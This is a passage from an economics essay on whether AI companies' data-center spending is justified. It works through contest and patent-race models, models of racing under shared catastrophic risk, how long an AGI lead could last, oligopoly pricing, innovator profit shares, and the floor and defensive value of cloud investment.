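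Overconfidence raises spending only up to a point. With n firms, spending peaks when each firm believes its dollars count for n − 1 times as much as they actually do. Five firms that each believed their dollars counted for four times as much would spend $250 billion each. If they were more overconfident than that, they would spend less, because a firm that is sure it is far ahead sees little reason to spend more.

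*Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites a series of laboratory studies, and two surveys of them, in which players often spent more than the equilibrium predicts. In one experiment, the overspending was worst when the prize was small. These results may not apply to company boards, which have tens of billions of dollars at stake and advisers and lenders to restrain them. Still, they are a reason not to treat the equilibrium as an upper limit on spending.

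### Patent races

Spending on AI may bring AGI sooner and affect who gets there first. Models of patent races include both effects. Loury (1979) set up one of the earliest in *Market Structure and Innovation*. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, describe the firms in Loury's model as competing for a "constant, known, perpetual flow of rewards" that only the first to innovate receives. Each firm decides once how much to invest.

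A simple example with invented figures shows why rivals would spend more than a single owner. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AGI is achievable, the prize is again $20 trillion, and money received later loses value at 10% a year. If AGI is achievable, an investment of $40 billion means an average wait of ten years, and each doubling of the investment halves that wait. The firms pay at the start.

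A company that owned every laboratory would spend $160 billion in total, wait two and a half years on average for the prize, and expect a profit of $640 billion. Five competing firms would each spend about $154 billion, or $770 billion in total, and cut the average wait to about six months. The additional $610 billion in spending would add only about $151 billion to the expected value of the prize by making it arrive earlier.

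A single owner counts only the benefit of getting the prize sooner, while a competing firm also counts the chance of taking the prize from someone else. That chance is worth a great deal to the firm but nothing to the firms as a group. Entry adds to the problem, since free entry into such a race leads to overinvestment, according to Ozdenoren and Erkurt's summary of Loury's result.

The public may gain from earlier innovation even when the firms don't, so spending that wastes the firms' money could still benefit society. But *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) presents a model in which competition in research can push innovation past the social optimum. The model allows for differences in the speed of research, the number of laboratories and the risks they take. Under some conditions, firms do research too fast and take too few risks. Dasgupta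 and Stiglitz also find that a monopolist can sometimes profit by investing early enough to keep challengers out, which could apply to an AI company with an established business to protect.

A patent race can therefore explain total industry spending that looks excessive, even if every firm has sensible expectations. But spending still depends on the expected prize. In the example, both the single owner and the rivals would spend less if AGI were less likely to be achievable and the prize were no larger.

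### Models of the AI race

Recent models apply these ideas to AI, and most add the risk of a catastrophe that would harm every competitor. They are mainly about how fast firms move and when they stop, rather than how much they invest.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, has two players who must decide whether to deploy AGI first. Tan uses the term for a system that performs every human cognitive task at superhuman speed, which is a higher bar than the usual one. In the winner-take-all case, the leader pays a cost I. If the system is safe, which has a probability s, the leader gets the prize V. If it isn't, both players suffer a loss of D. Their expected payoffs are

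leader: s × V − (1 − s) × D − I

follower: −(1 − s) × D.

A catastrophe would cost a player the same whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect the choice between the two. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of being safe, deployment costs $200 billion, the prize is $1 trillion, and a catastrophe would cost each player $2 trillion. The leader loses $700 billion on average, while the follower loses $1 trillion. Each player would therefore rather lead, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed. With these costs and odds, this is true for any prize between $400 billion and $2.4 trillion, a range Tan calls the "suicide region."

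This mechanism can produce heavy investment with a negative expected return, but it doesn't extend to ordinary financial losses. If D is zero in the example, the follower gets nothing and a player leads only when leading at least breaks even, so the range disappears. The result also assumes that the rival will deploy if the player waits. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players can choose restraint before a race begins, and can keep to it if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of moving first.

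At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would also prefer that, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and try to explain the difficulty.

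In one model, two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. A firm earns more when its own technology improves and less when its rival's does. Each advance at the frontier adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, both go at least as far as a monopolist would. They stop at some point because the danger outweighs the gain from pulling ahead, and each knows that if it stops, its rival will too.

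In one example, a formula related to Tullock's divides the market between two firms. With illustrative values, the firms would stop at a technology level of about 1.0 if neither could win market share from the other. When progress does win market share, the leading firm stops between 1.9 and 3.5. Both firms may keep going until disaster if a firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped, or if neither trusts the other to be rational.

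Rivalry can make two firms take AI development much further than either would alone. But the model includes the risk of disaster and leaves out the financial cost of progress, so it can't be used to estimate how many billions the firms would spend.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify what makes companies hurry. In the paper, three laboratories start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. When they compete, they put half of their computing power into research and reach the goal in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would put almost none into research and take 69 months.

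Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger for a laboratory to accept it, measuring danger by the hazard (the rate at which a catastrophe would occur) added up over the whole period. A laboratory in the race accepts the delay only if it cuts that total by at least 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points under the common rule. Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 come from the ordinary cost of waiting for money, 0.5 from each laboratory counting only its own share of the danger it creates, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

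In Gan's model, the contest supplies about nine-tenths of the incentive to hurry, but this figure depends on the assumption that competing laboratories put 50% of their computing into research. Gan set the effect of an early arrival on the odds of winning so that the laboratories would choose exactly that share, rather than measuring the effect in the real contest. The fitted value means that a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. If the contest were half as decisive, research would fall to 8% of computing.

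The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk also depends on how it is calculated. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the laboratories first take full account of the danger they create, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it drops to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of the 75% that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan reports all of these figures and describes the calibration as illustrative.

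The model applies poorly to a firm that thinks AGI is unlikely, because its scenario starts when AI can already do much of the work of building AI. In the model, computing capacity also doubles every six months whatever the laboratories decide, so competition affects how they use their data centers but not how many they build.

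## Whether the leader in AI would take most of the value

In the earlier examples, a single firm wins a $20 trillion prize and keeps all of it. For that to happen, the first company to build AGI would have to stay ahead of its rivals, be able to charge far more than its costs because of its lead, and hold on to the profit. A company could do one of these without the others.

The value of the prize depends heavily on how long the lead lasts. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, a profit of $2 trillion a year is worth $20 trillion if it lasts forever, but only $12.3 trillion if it lasts ten years. A firm that spent $200 billion for a 20% chance of leading would break even at an arrival probability of 5% if the lead were permanent, 8% if it lasted ten years, 20% if it lasted three years, and 55% if it lasted one year.

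### How long a lead could last

The main reason to expect a lasting lead is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. The firm with the best model could run many copies of it as researchers, and so might build the next model before anyone else.

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. If some measure of AI ability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If AI speeds up research until ability doubles every month, a six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. Customers may then no longer want the rival's product, even though the rival is still only six months behind. The gap would narrow if progress slowed or the rival found a way to copy the leader.

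Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a "key part of the investment thesis" at a conference in August 2026, according to Efrati in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*. The Next Web reports that he also said current AI revenues don't sustain the industry's capital spending. His remarks connect that spending to self-improving AI much more directly than Alphabet's October results did.

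AI already does a good deal of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) examines how coding agents are changing the company's own work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports from it that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

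Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI agents a day. At that rate, one researcher would use nearly $6 million worth over 250 working days, so a lab with more money and chips can get more research done. OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components while people remained involved. A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the development of Google's Gemini models in August, sounded more enthusiastic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

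Both accounts could be right, because AI could help a lab release models more often without making the whole research process much faster. Code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from roughly 44% of the total in April to 91% in September, yet about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a run of successful launches, and success encourages people to view their own methods generously.

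Even a large acceleration wouldn't give one firm a lasting lead if its rivals had it too. 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are also developing systems that improve themselves. Recursive, a startup that specializes in such systems, has raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, so its investors presumably think a newcomer can still compete.

User data might produce a lasting lead even without automated research. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models a market in which the best AI attracts the most users, and their feedback improves the AI, which attracts more users. Old data loses its value over time. If firms learn from new data fast enough to more than offset that loss, even firms that start out equal grow apart, and a small early advantage grows until one firm dominates.

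As a simplified example, suppose the extra data from being ahead adds 30% to a firm's lead each year, while the lead loses 20% as old data ages. The lead then grows by 10% a year. If the extra data adds only 10%, the lead shrinks by 10% a year. Zhang and Zhang's simulations reproduce this kind of threshold between growing and shrinking leads, but they don't establish which side of it today's AI companies are on.

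The same economic model contains a reason to value leadership less. Customers pay for how good an AI model is compared with the alternatives, so each firm's progress makes its rivals' existing models less valuable. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect. It also applies to the leader, so a firm that won the race would have to keep investing heavily to stay in front, and its prize would be only what remained after that spending.

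### Who was ahead in late 2026

Leads in the existing market have been short. On September 30, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on an index of AI models' intelligence, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google's previous model above its smaller Flash class had scored 30, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored 41. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), from the same testing firm, put Google's next model in first place on October 28, although only selected users could try it. Within three weeks Google had lost first place. On November 18 the firm ranked another new Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

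Google was unusually rich for a company that had fallen behind, with a parent company spending about $200 billion a year. Its recovery is some evidence that money can buy a place at the front, as step 3 of the argument assumes. But it counts against the idea in step 2 that the leading firm stays ahead, because Google caught up despite whatever data and research tools the leaders had built up.

Customers can also switch providers quickly. 商傳媒 reports that after the release of Neon, spending on Google's models passed spending on OpenAI's at OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so its customers are probably less loyal than a bank that has built its software around one model.

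Rivals a few months behind can also limit what the leader charges. By an informal estimate from 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about eight months behind the frontier and cost around a twentieth as much. So a customer who can wait eight months for a given level of ability can save about 95%.

How much the leader can charge then depends on what the eight months are worth. In a February 2026 interview, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that an AI's advice to restart a computer might be worth a few cents, while its advice to a drug company on how to rearrange a molecule might be worth tens of millions of dollars. So a small advantage in ability could be very profitable in drug design but worth almost nothing in technical support.

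The lag could also get shorter. Zhang and Zhang note that rivals can copy a model's abilities by stealing its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) or by distillation, training another model on its outputs. It is hard to say whether rivals could copy AGI as easily. Its owner might not sell access to it, but would then have to make money from it some other way.

All of these observations come from a period when people still guided most of the research, so they don't rule out a much more durable lead once AI can do nearly all of it. They do show that a firm can't count on keeping its present position until then.

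### Profits without a monopoly

Several firms could share the market and still do very well. Amodei made this case in the same interview, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He expects AI to resemble cloud computing, which has three or perhaps four large providers. Facebook became dominant through network effects, meaning each new user made it more useful to the others. In cloud computing and, in Amodei's view, in AI, the cost of entry limits the number of firms. A newcomer might have to invest $100 billion and match skills that existing firms had built up over years, and its entry would reduce the profits that made the market attractive.

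Amodei referred to the Cournot equilibrium, which comes from a standard model of competition among a few firms. Each firm decides how much to sell, knowing that selling more lowers the price. In the simplest version, the firms have identical products and costs, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. With n firms, each then earns 4 ÷ (n + 1)² times a monopolist's profit.

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which each firm spends $200 billion and a monopoly on AGI would be worth $20 trillion. It shows how probable the arrival of AGI must be for each firm to break even, both when one firm wins everything and when all the firms share the market.

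| Firms | Combined profit, compared with a monopoly | Break-even if one wins everything | Break-even if all share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 75% | 3% | 4% |
| 4 | 64% | 4% | 6% |
| 5 | 56% | 5% | 9% |

If Amodei is right about the kind of competition to expect, the argument for spending at low odds still holds even without a single winner, though the break-even probability is a little higher.

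Amodei also expects prices to hold up because the models differ. Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different kinds of coding, whereas one company's cloud servers are much like another's. He heads a company that needs investors, so he has a reason to predict healthy margins. He also has a reason to avoid predicting a monopoly, and he joked that his lawyers never want him to say the word.

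Patel objected that the three leading firms weren't making a profit. Amodei answered with a hypothetical model that costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns $2 billion over its life. The company loses money that year only because it is spending $10 billion on the next model. Amodei expects profits to appear once training costs stop growing so fast.

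Patel wasn't satisfied, because a lab can charge a good price only while the alternatives are worse. A lab that stopped training new models might have a couple of months of profit before customers left. Amodei denied that the industry would need endless technical progress to be profitable, and again compared it to cloud computing. That comparison doesn't fully answer Patel, because a cloud provider doesn't have to compete with last year's servers at a twentieth of the price.

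Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI boom, compares AI companies to airlines. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) summarizes an article in which he argues that these companies have no technical advantage that rivals can't match. He says they build nearly the same product, fight price wars, pay enormous running costs and, like airlines, depend on outside suppliers for their most expensive equipment. Marcus doesn't expect any of them to gain the near-monopolies that today's technology giants have.

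Economic theory also predicts this outcome when firms sell identical products, have the same costs and can each serve every customer. They undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of supply, and two firms are enough to eliminate the profit. Firms in this model compete by cutting prices, whereas in Amodei's version they compete by deciding how much to sell. While computing power is scarce, Amodei's version looks more realistic, because a firm with no spare capacity gains little from cutting its price. A glut of data centers would make the airline comparison more apt.

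Some evidence suggests that AI companies compete on price. At launch, Google's Argon cost $1.99 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra, which had the same score. OpenAI's own GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point lower and cost about 74 cents. But Argon's price included a temporary 50% discount. At the full price of $3.98, it would cost more than GPT-6 Astra, so Google evidently hoped to charge more later.

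Ma reports that Microsoft was considering open models as cheaper alternatives to OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and might offer the Chinese model DeepSeek in one of its own products. Security researchers said that the Chinese company Zhipu could match American models at finding security bugs, though Anthropic and OpenAI remained ahead at other tasks.

Marcus also argued that ever-larger data centers had failed to fix the models' errors. That claim has held up less well, since Argon's gains three months later came partly from making fewer false statements. The airline comparison doesn't depend on this claim, because passenger jets also improved enormously, but every airline could buy them.

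Amodei himself raised a more basic objection to lasting profits. If AI can build AI, that ability might spread through the whole economy until no company is protected from competitors. He thought this would happen well after the arrival of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Patel thought it might happen sooner for AI developers than for other businesses, because AGI would make raw intelligence abundant, AI research depends heavily on it, and new methods in the field already spread unusually fast. Recursive self-improvement could therefore either extend the leader's advantage or help its competitors catch up.

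### How much innovators keep

William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimates how much of an innovation's value to society the innovator usually keeps. In the paper's model, an innovation lowers the cost of producing something. The innovator keeps part of the saving by pricing above the new cost, and customers get the rest through lower prices. The innovator's share shrinks as competitors imitate the innovation.

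Profits should rise more during periods of fast productivity growth if innovators keep a larger share of the gains. Using data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of the saving from their innovations, and judged that this profit then shrinks by about 20% a year. By his estimate, they capture about 2.2% of an innovation's value to society over its life.

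As a rough illustration, an innovation that saves $100 a year forever is worth $1,000 today at a discount rate of 10%. If the innovator earns $7 in the first year and a fifth less each year than the year before, those earnings are worth about $23 today, or 2.3% of the saving's value.

If innovators as a group kept the same 2.2% share of AGI's value, a $20 trillion prize would require AGI to be worth about $900 trillion to society. That is equivalent to $90 trillion a year forever, a large part of what the world now produces. A firm with several successful rivals would get less than the full 2.2%.

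However, an average over half a century of innovations may be a poor guide to AGI. *Social and Private Rates of Return from Industrial Innovations* (Mansfield et al., 1977) reports a median return of 25% for the innovators and 56% for society across 17 individual innovations. Those figures loosely suggest that some innovators keep nearly half of the benefit.

The owner of AGI might also do better than an ordinary innovator by using the technology itself, for instance to design and patent drugs, instead of selling cheap AI to drug companies. If the owner kept 30% of the gains at first and lost only 5% of its profit a year, it would capture 20% of the total, so AGI would need to be worth only $100 trillion to yield a $20 trillion prize. But if AGI made copying easier, the profit could erode faster than in Nordhaus's data.

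Governments could also take some of the prize. A special tax that took half of it would double the break-even probability in the earlier example from 5% to 10%. An ordinary profit tax might not change that probability, provided the firm could deduct its whole outlay even if AGI never arrived, because the government would then bear the same share of the cost as it took of the gain.

Regulators might break up a dominant firm, force it to lower its prices or limit who can buy from it. Ma reports that the Trump administration had limited access to the most advanced American models by June 2026, which could push Anthropic's customers toward other suppliers. A government might also take control of a company whose AI had great military value. The United States similarly kept atomic energy as a state monopoly for years after the Second World War.

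Such interventions would be most likely where the prize was largest. A firm that earned a few hundred billion dollars a year from AI might only have to pay its taxes, while one that came to control much of the economy would probably face intervention. This flattens the payoff at the top, making it less convex. Rescuing failing companies would make the payoff more convex by limiting their losses. Marcus thinks governments might attempt a rescue if a crash threatened banks or pensions, and OpenAI briefly suggested government support for data center financing before backing away.

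### What happens to spending when firms share the prize

Suppose again that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving and would bring the industry $20 trillion, so the expected prize is $1 trillion, but that five firms will split it equally whatever they spend. Each expects to receive $200 billion. Spending more doesn't increase a firm's share, so each should spend as little as it can. In the lottery contest for the same prize, the five firms spent $160 billion each and expected a profit of only $40 billion.

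Equal sharing can still lead to large budgets if a firm must spend a lot to get any share. Suppose customers ignore every model below a certain standard, and reaching that standard costs $150 billion. All five firms then spend $150 billion, and each expects a profit of $50 billion. They break even at the same arrival probability as five firms in a winner-take-all race with the same outlay, because a guaranteed fifth of the prize is worth as much on average as a one-in-five chance of all of it.

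The AI industry probably falls in between, with several profitable firms but larger rewards for those near the top. If the five firms split half of the expected prize equally and compete for the other half as in the lottery contest, each spends $80 billion. If they split 80% equally and compete for the rest, each spends $32 billion.

Firms may compete just as hard when nobody wins outright. Suppose each firm's share of the profit equals its share of total spending, so that a firm that does 30% of the spending gets 30% of the profit. This is the lottery formula with a share of the profit in place of a chance of winning, so the five firms again spend $160 billion each. All of them make money if AGI arrives, but together they still spend 80% of the expected prize.

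Step 2 of the argument can therefore be weaker than "most of the value goes to one firm". It is enough that a firm's profit depends heavily on how its spending compares with its rivals', and that the industry as a whole earns a large profit. Competition for customers can reduce the industry's profit. If five firms shared the market as in the Cournot model, their combined profit would be 56% of a monopolist's, and in the last example each would spend about $89 billion instead of $160 billion.

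The airline comparison is much more damaging to the case for heavy investment. If price wars eliminated the profit from selling AGI, even a firm that was certain AGI would arrive couldn't use that profit to justify its spending.

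## What the spending earns without AGI, and what staying out would cost

A company that never wins the race to AGI still owns its data centers. It can rent them to cloud customers, use them for its own products or sell the chips. The floor value of an investment is what it earns or can be sold for if AGI doesn't arrive. A high enough floor value could justify a company's spending even if price wars wiped out the profit from AGI.

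Call the floor F, measured in today's money and after running costs. If the firm collects it whether or not AGI arrives, its expected profit is

p × q × V + F − C,

and the break-even probability becomes

p = (C − F) ÷ (q × V).

In the earlier example, a firm spends $200 billion for a 20% chance of leading. If ordinary business returns $150 billion of that, only $50 billion rides on AGI. With a $20 trillion prize, the break-even arrival probability falls from 5% to 1.25%. (It would be 1.3% if the arrival of AGI wiped out the ordinary business.)

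| Floor value | Break-even, $20 trillion prize | Break-even, $2 trillion prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 50% |
| $100 billion | 2.5% | 25% |
| $150 billion | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| $180 billion | 0.5% | 5% |
| $200 billion | 0% | 0% |

A floor can make up for a much smaller prize. A firm with a floor of $180 billion and a $2 trillion prize needs no more confidence in AGI than a firm with no floor and a $20 trillion prize.

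### Cloud demand in autumn 2026

Most of the evidence that the spending would earn a lot even without AGI comes from cloud computing. Google Cloud's revenue grew 35% year over year in the third quarter of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) puts growth at 82% in the second quarter of 2026. Growth reached 103% in the third quarter, when revenue was $30.7 billion. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release reports 48% growth for Azure, its cloud platform. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, notes that the company had never before published Azure's quarterly revenue.

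The cloud businesses also make money. Google Cloud's quarterly operating profit roughly tripled in a year, to $11.1 billion (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Amazon's cloud division earned $17.8 billion, up from $11.4 billion, on revenue of $46 billion, according to the company's release (Newsroom America, 2026, *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%*).

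Customers have committed to buy much more. At the end of September, Microsoft had a backlog of $677 billion in business contracts, which is revenue customers had agreed to pay but the company had not yet earned. That was up from $392 billion a year earlier, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet's backlog was $567.7 billion. That is far less than the $924 billion Alphabet has promised its own suppliers.

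Revenue from a contract counts toward the return without AGI only if the customer would still pay if AGI never arrived. Some of the largest customers are AI developers that may depend on investors who hope for AGI. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that a substantial part of Microsoft's new bookings in 2025 came from OpenAI. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) puts OpenAI's payments at about $10 billion of Microsoft's $92.3 billion revenue in the latest quarter. If that figure is right and most of the money was for Azure, OpenAI supplied nearly 30% of Azure's revenue that quarter.

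If hopes for AGI faded, such customers might be unable to raise money, and the floor would drop just when a cloud company needed it. If $50 billion of the $150 billion floor came from them, losing it would double the break-even probability from 1.25% to 2.5%. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion in guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, and it is most likely to have to pay if the AI business disappoints.

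Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged part of this danger in 2025. CRN Asia reported that he favored "fungible" capacity, which can switch between uses, and said Microsoft didn't want a business in which all the demand was for one service. A data center that can also store files and run ordinary software earns more in the worst case than one useful only for training AI.

Cash flow is harder to interpret. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash over the twelve months to September, 29% more than a year earlier, yet its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. A firm pays for a data center before it earns anything, so a fast-growing cloud business can have negative free cash flow even if every project eventually makes a profit. Whether the projects make a profit depends on how long the equipment keeps generating revenue.

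### How fast the equipment loses value

Directions on Microsoft reports that about half of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter of 2025 went to chips and the other half to assets meant to last 15 years or more. The buildings would probably still be useful after an AI slump, but the chips might not be. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, by David Cahn of Sequoia Capital, cites industry experts who think nobody will train a frontier model in the same data center twice. By the time the first model is finished, the chips are out of date and the leading clusters are larger.

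Older chips can still run finished models and do other work, so they don't become worthless when a lab stops training on them. But if AI demand collapsed and a company tried to sell its chips, its rivals would probably be selling theirs too.

Current profits include only part of the cost of this equipment, because accountants spread an asset's cost over its expected life. The charge for each period is called depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, up 49% in a year, while Rijo puts the rise in its capex at 114%. If Alphabet divides its spending as Microsoft did, and if chips last six years and buildings 15, a year of spending at the latest pace would add about $6 billion to depreciation each quarter, more than half of Google Cloud's current profit. If the chips lasted only three years, it would add about $10 billion.

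### How much of the spending ordinary demand could justify

Alphabet's accounts allow a rough estimate of what the spending earns. The company invested $132 billion between July 2025 and June 2026. By the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's operating profit was running about $30 billion a year higher than twelve months earlier, and Alphabet's depreciation about $11 billion a year higher. Depreciation uses no cash, so the cloud business may have been bringing in up to $41 billion a year more cash than before.

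If that continued, Alphabet would recover the $132 billion with a 10% return in about four years, before tax. If half of the extra income disappeared, six years of the remainder would be worth about $90 billion, or two-thirds of the spending. On these assumptions, ordinary demand could justify between two-thirds and all of that year's spending. The $150 billion floor in the example is within that range, at three-quarters of the example's spending.

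The estimate may overstate what the spending earns, because some of the growth came from older data centers and from sales of Google's AI chip systems that customers install themselves. It may also understate it, because some of the $132 billion went into research, Search and buildings that had not yet opened.

Later spending will have to earn more to pay back as quickly. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capex should reach $300 billion in 2027. That would have to add about $93 billion a year to income, more than twice the increase in the past year. Growth on that scale is possible. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the company's cloud division to become a business of more than $1 trillion within five to ten years, though he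 also has a very large budget to defend.

Observers disagree about whether there is enough demand. The technology analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, thought Alphabet's problem was paying for its data centers, not finding customers. Google DeepMind's Sekhon thought current AI revenues were too low to sustain the spending. Both could be right, because customer revenue might cover the cost of a data center over several years even if this year's revenue falls far short of this year's construction spending.

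Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, judge each part of the industry separately. They find that actual revenue and high margins substantially support the largest infrastructure companies, but they see signs of a bubble in speculative data center projects and some privately held AI developers. They point out that whether an investment pays back depends on how long the equipment lasts, how fully it is used and what customers will pay.

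### The cost of staying out

A firm may also spend to protect its existing profits. The defensive value of that spending is the part of those profits it would lose if rivals advanced and it did not.

Cahn begins an essay for Sequoia Capital by asking what you would do if you knew AI would transform the world as much as the internet did, and you owned the only AI company. Cahn thinks you would take your time: you would wait for some revenue, see how the cooling systems performed, and put new power plants in the right places. You wouldn't commit to several years of construction at once, because the best design for a data center changes along with the models. So someone can be certain that AI will transform the world and still think companies are building too fast.

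Cahn attributes the hurry to competition among Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which share a very profitable cloud market. Cahn's essay values that market at $250 billion, but the three companies' cloud businesses now take in about $440 billion a year between them. When one of them builds more, the others risk losing customers if they don't follow. Land, power and labor are scarce, so a company that waits may lose them to a rival. Smaller companies feel this pressure even more strongly. Cahn suggests that overbuilding may be rational for the giants, because only companies that can survive large write-offs can then afford to compete.

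The cost of staying out can justify an investment that is certain to lose money. Suppose that price wars have eliminated the profit from selling AGI, so there is no prize. A firm can invest $200 billion with a floor of $150 billion. If it stays out and rivals reach AGI, it loses existing business worth $1 trillion. Its gains and losses, in billions of dollars, are:

| | AGI-level progress | No AGI-level progress |
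| --- | --- | --- |
| Invest | −50 | −50 |
| Stay out | −1,000 | 0 |

If staying out cost nothing, both figures in the bottom row would be zero and the firm would never invest. With $1 trillion at risk, it should invest if it puts the chance of AGI above 5%, because 5% of $1 trillion is $50 billion.

If D is the defensive value, the break-even probability is

p = (C − F) ÷ (q × V + D).

Adding back a 20% chance of a $20 trillion prize lowers the break-even probability to 1%. Without the defensive value, it would be 1.25%. Defense therefore matters most to firms that expect little from the prize itself.

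D should include only losses that investing would prevent. In the table, keeping up with rivals is enough to save the old business, which fits Cahn's description of an oligopoly. If only the winner of the race kept its old business, investing would give the firm a one-in-five chance of saving it, and the break-even probability with no prize would rise from 5% to 25%. If price wars led many companies to sell good AI cheaply, the prize would shrink, and the defensive case for investing would also weaken, because D would be small for a firm that could stay out and buy what it needed.

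The profits at risk include those from Google's advertising and other consumer services, which earned $39.2 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $157 billion. At a 10% discount rate, permanently losing a tenth of that would cost $157 billion in present value. Gerut reports that growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and that investors feared AI was taking business from search. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the next day, despite record growth in its cloud business.

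Search revenue is still growing, so this is evidence of a threat rather than a loss. But AI doesn't have to reach AGI to draw people away from search, and Alphabet could sensibly invest to prevent that even if it saw no chance of AGI.

### How well the large firms are insulated

Andy Wu of Harvard Business School argued in a December 2025 Harvard Gazette interview, *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?*, that the largest technology companies had limited their exposure to AI. Microsoft had left most model development to OpenAI, Amazon would support any company's models, and Meta had given its own model away. Wu concluded that these companies didn't see the core technology as much of a business in itself. Other observers infer almost the opposite belief from the companies' budgets.

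Wu compared the industry to a gold rush. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI dig for gold, Nvidia sells the shovels, and Meta makes jewelry, because better AI from any source would improve its advertising and social media. Microsoft has more than one of these roles. Wu expected that if AI grew slowly, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would earn less from cloud computing than they would like but would avoid financial distress, because they would still have many other customers.

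Wu thought AI developers and neoclouds, which specialize in renting out AI chips, were much more exposed. Several neoclouds had borrowed to build data centers that they expected others to pay for. OpenAI had promised contracts worth $100 billion to several suppliers, far more than its revenue could cover. Such companies could fail if AI grew more slowly than their debts required, even if it still grew fast.

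The description of the giants fits less well a year later. Amazon's capex was $128 billion in 2025 and should be $220 billion in 2026. Alphabet, which also builds its own frontier models, raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June. Meta now talks of building superintelligence. Even so, Microsoft made a net profit of $36.6 billion in the latest quarter and returned $10.2 billion to shareholders. The giants could now lose a lot of money on AI, but their other businesses would still bring in more than most companies earn.

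### How much of the budget is still a bet

The more a firm's AI spending would earn without AGI, the easier the spending is to justify, but the less it is a bet on a small chance of a huge prize. If ordinary customers would return the whole $200 billion, the firm could justify spending it without any belief about AGI, and the prize would not help explain its budget.

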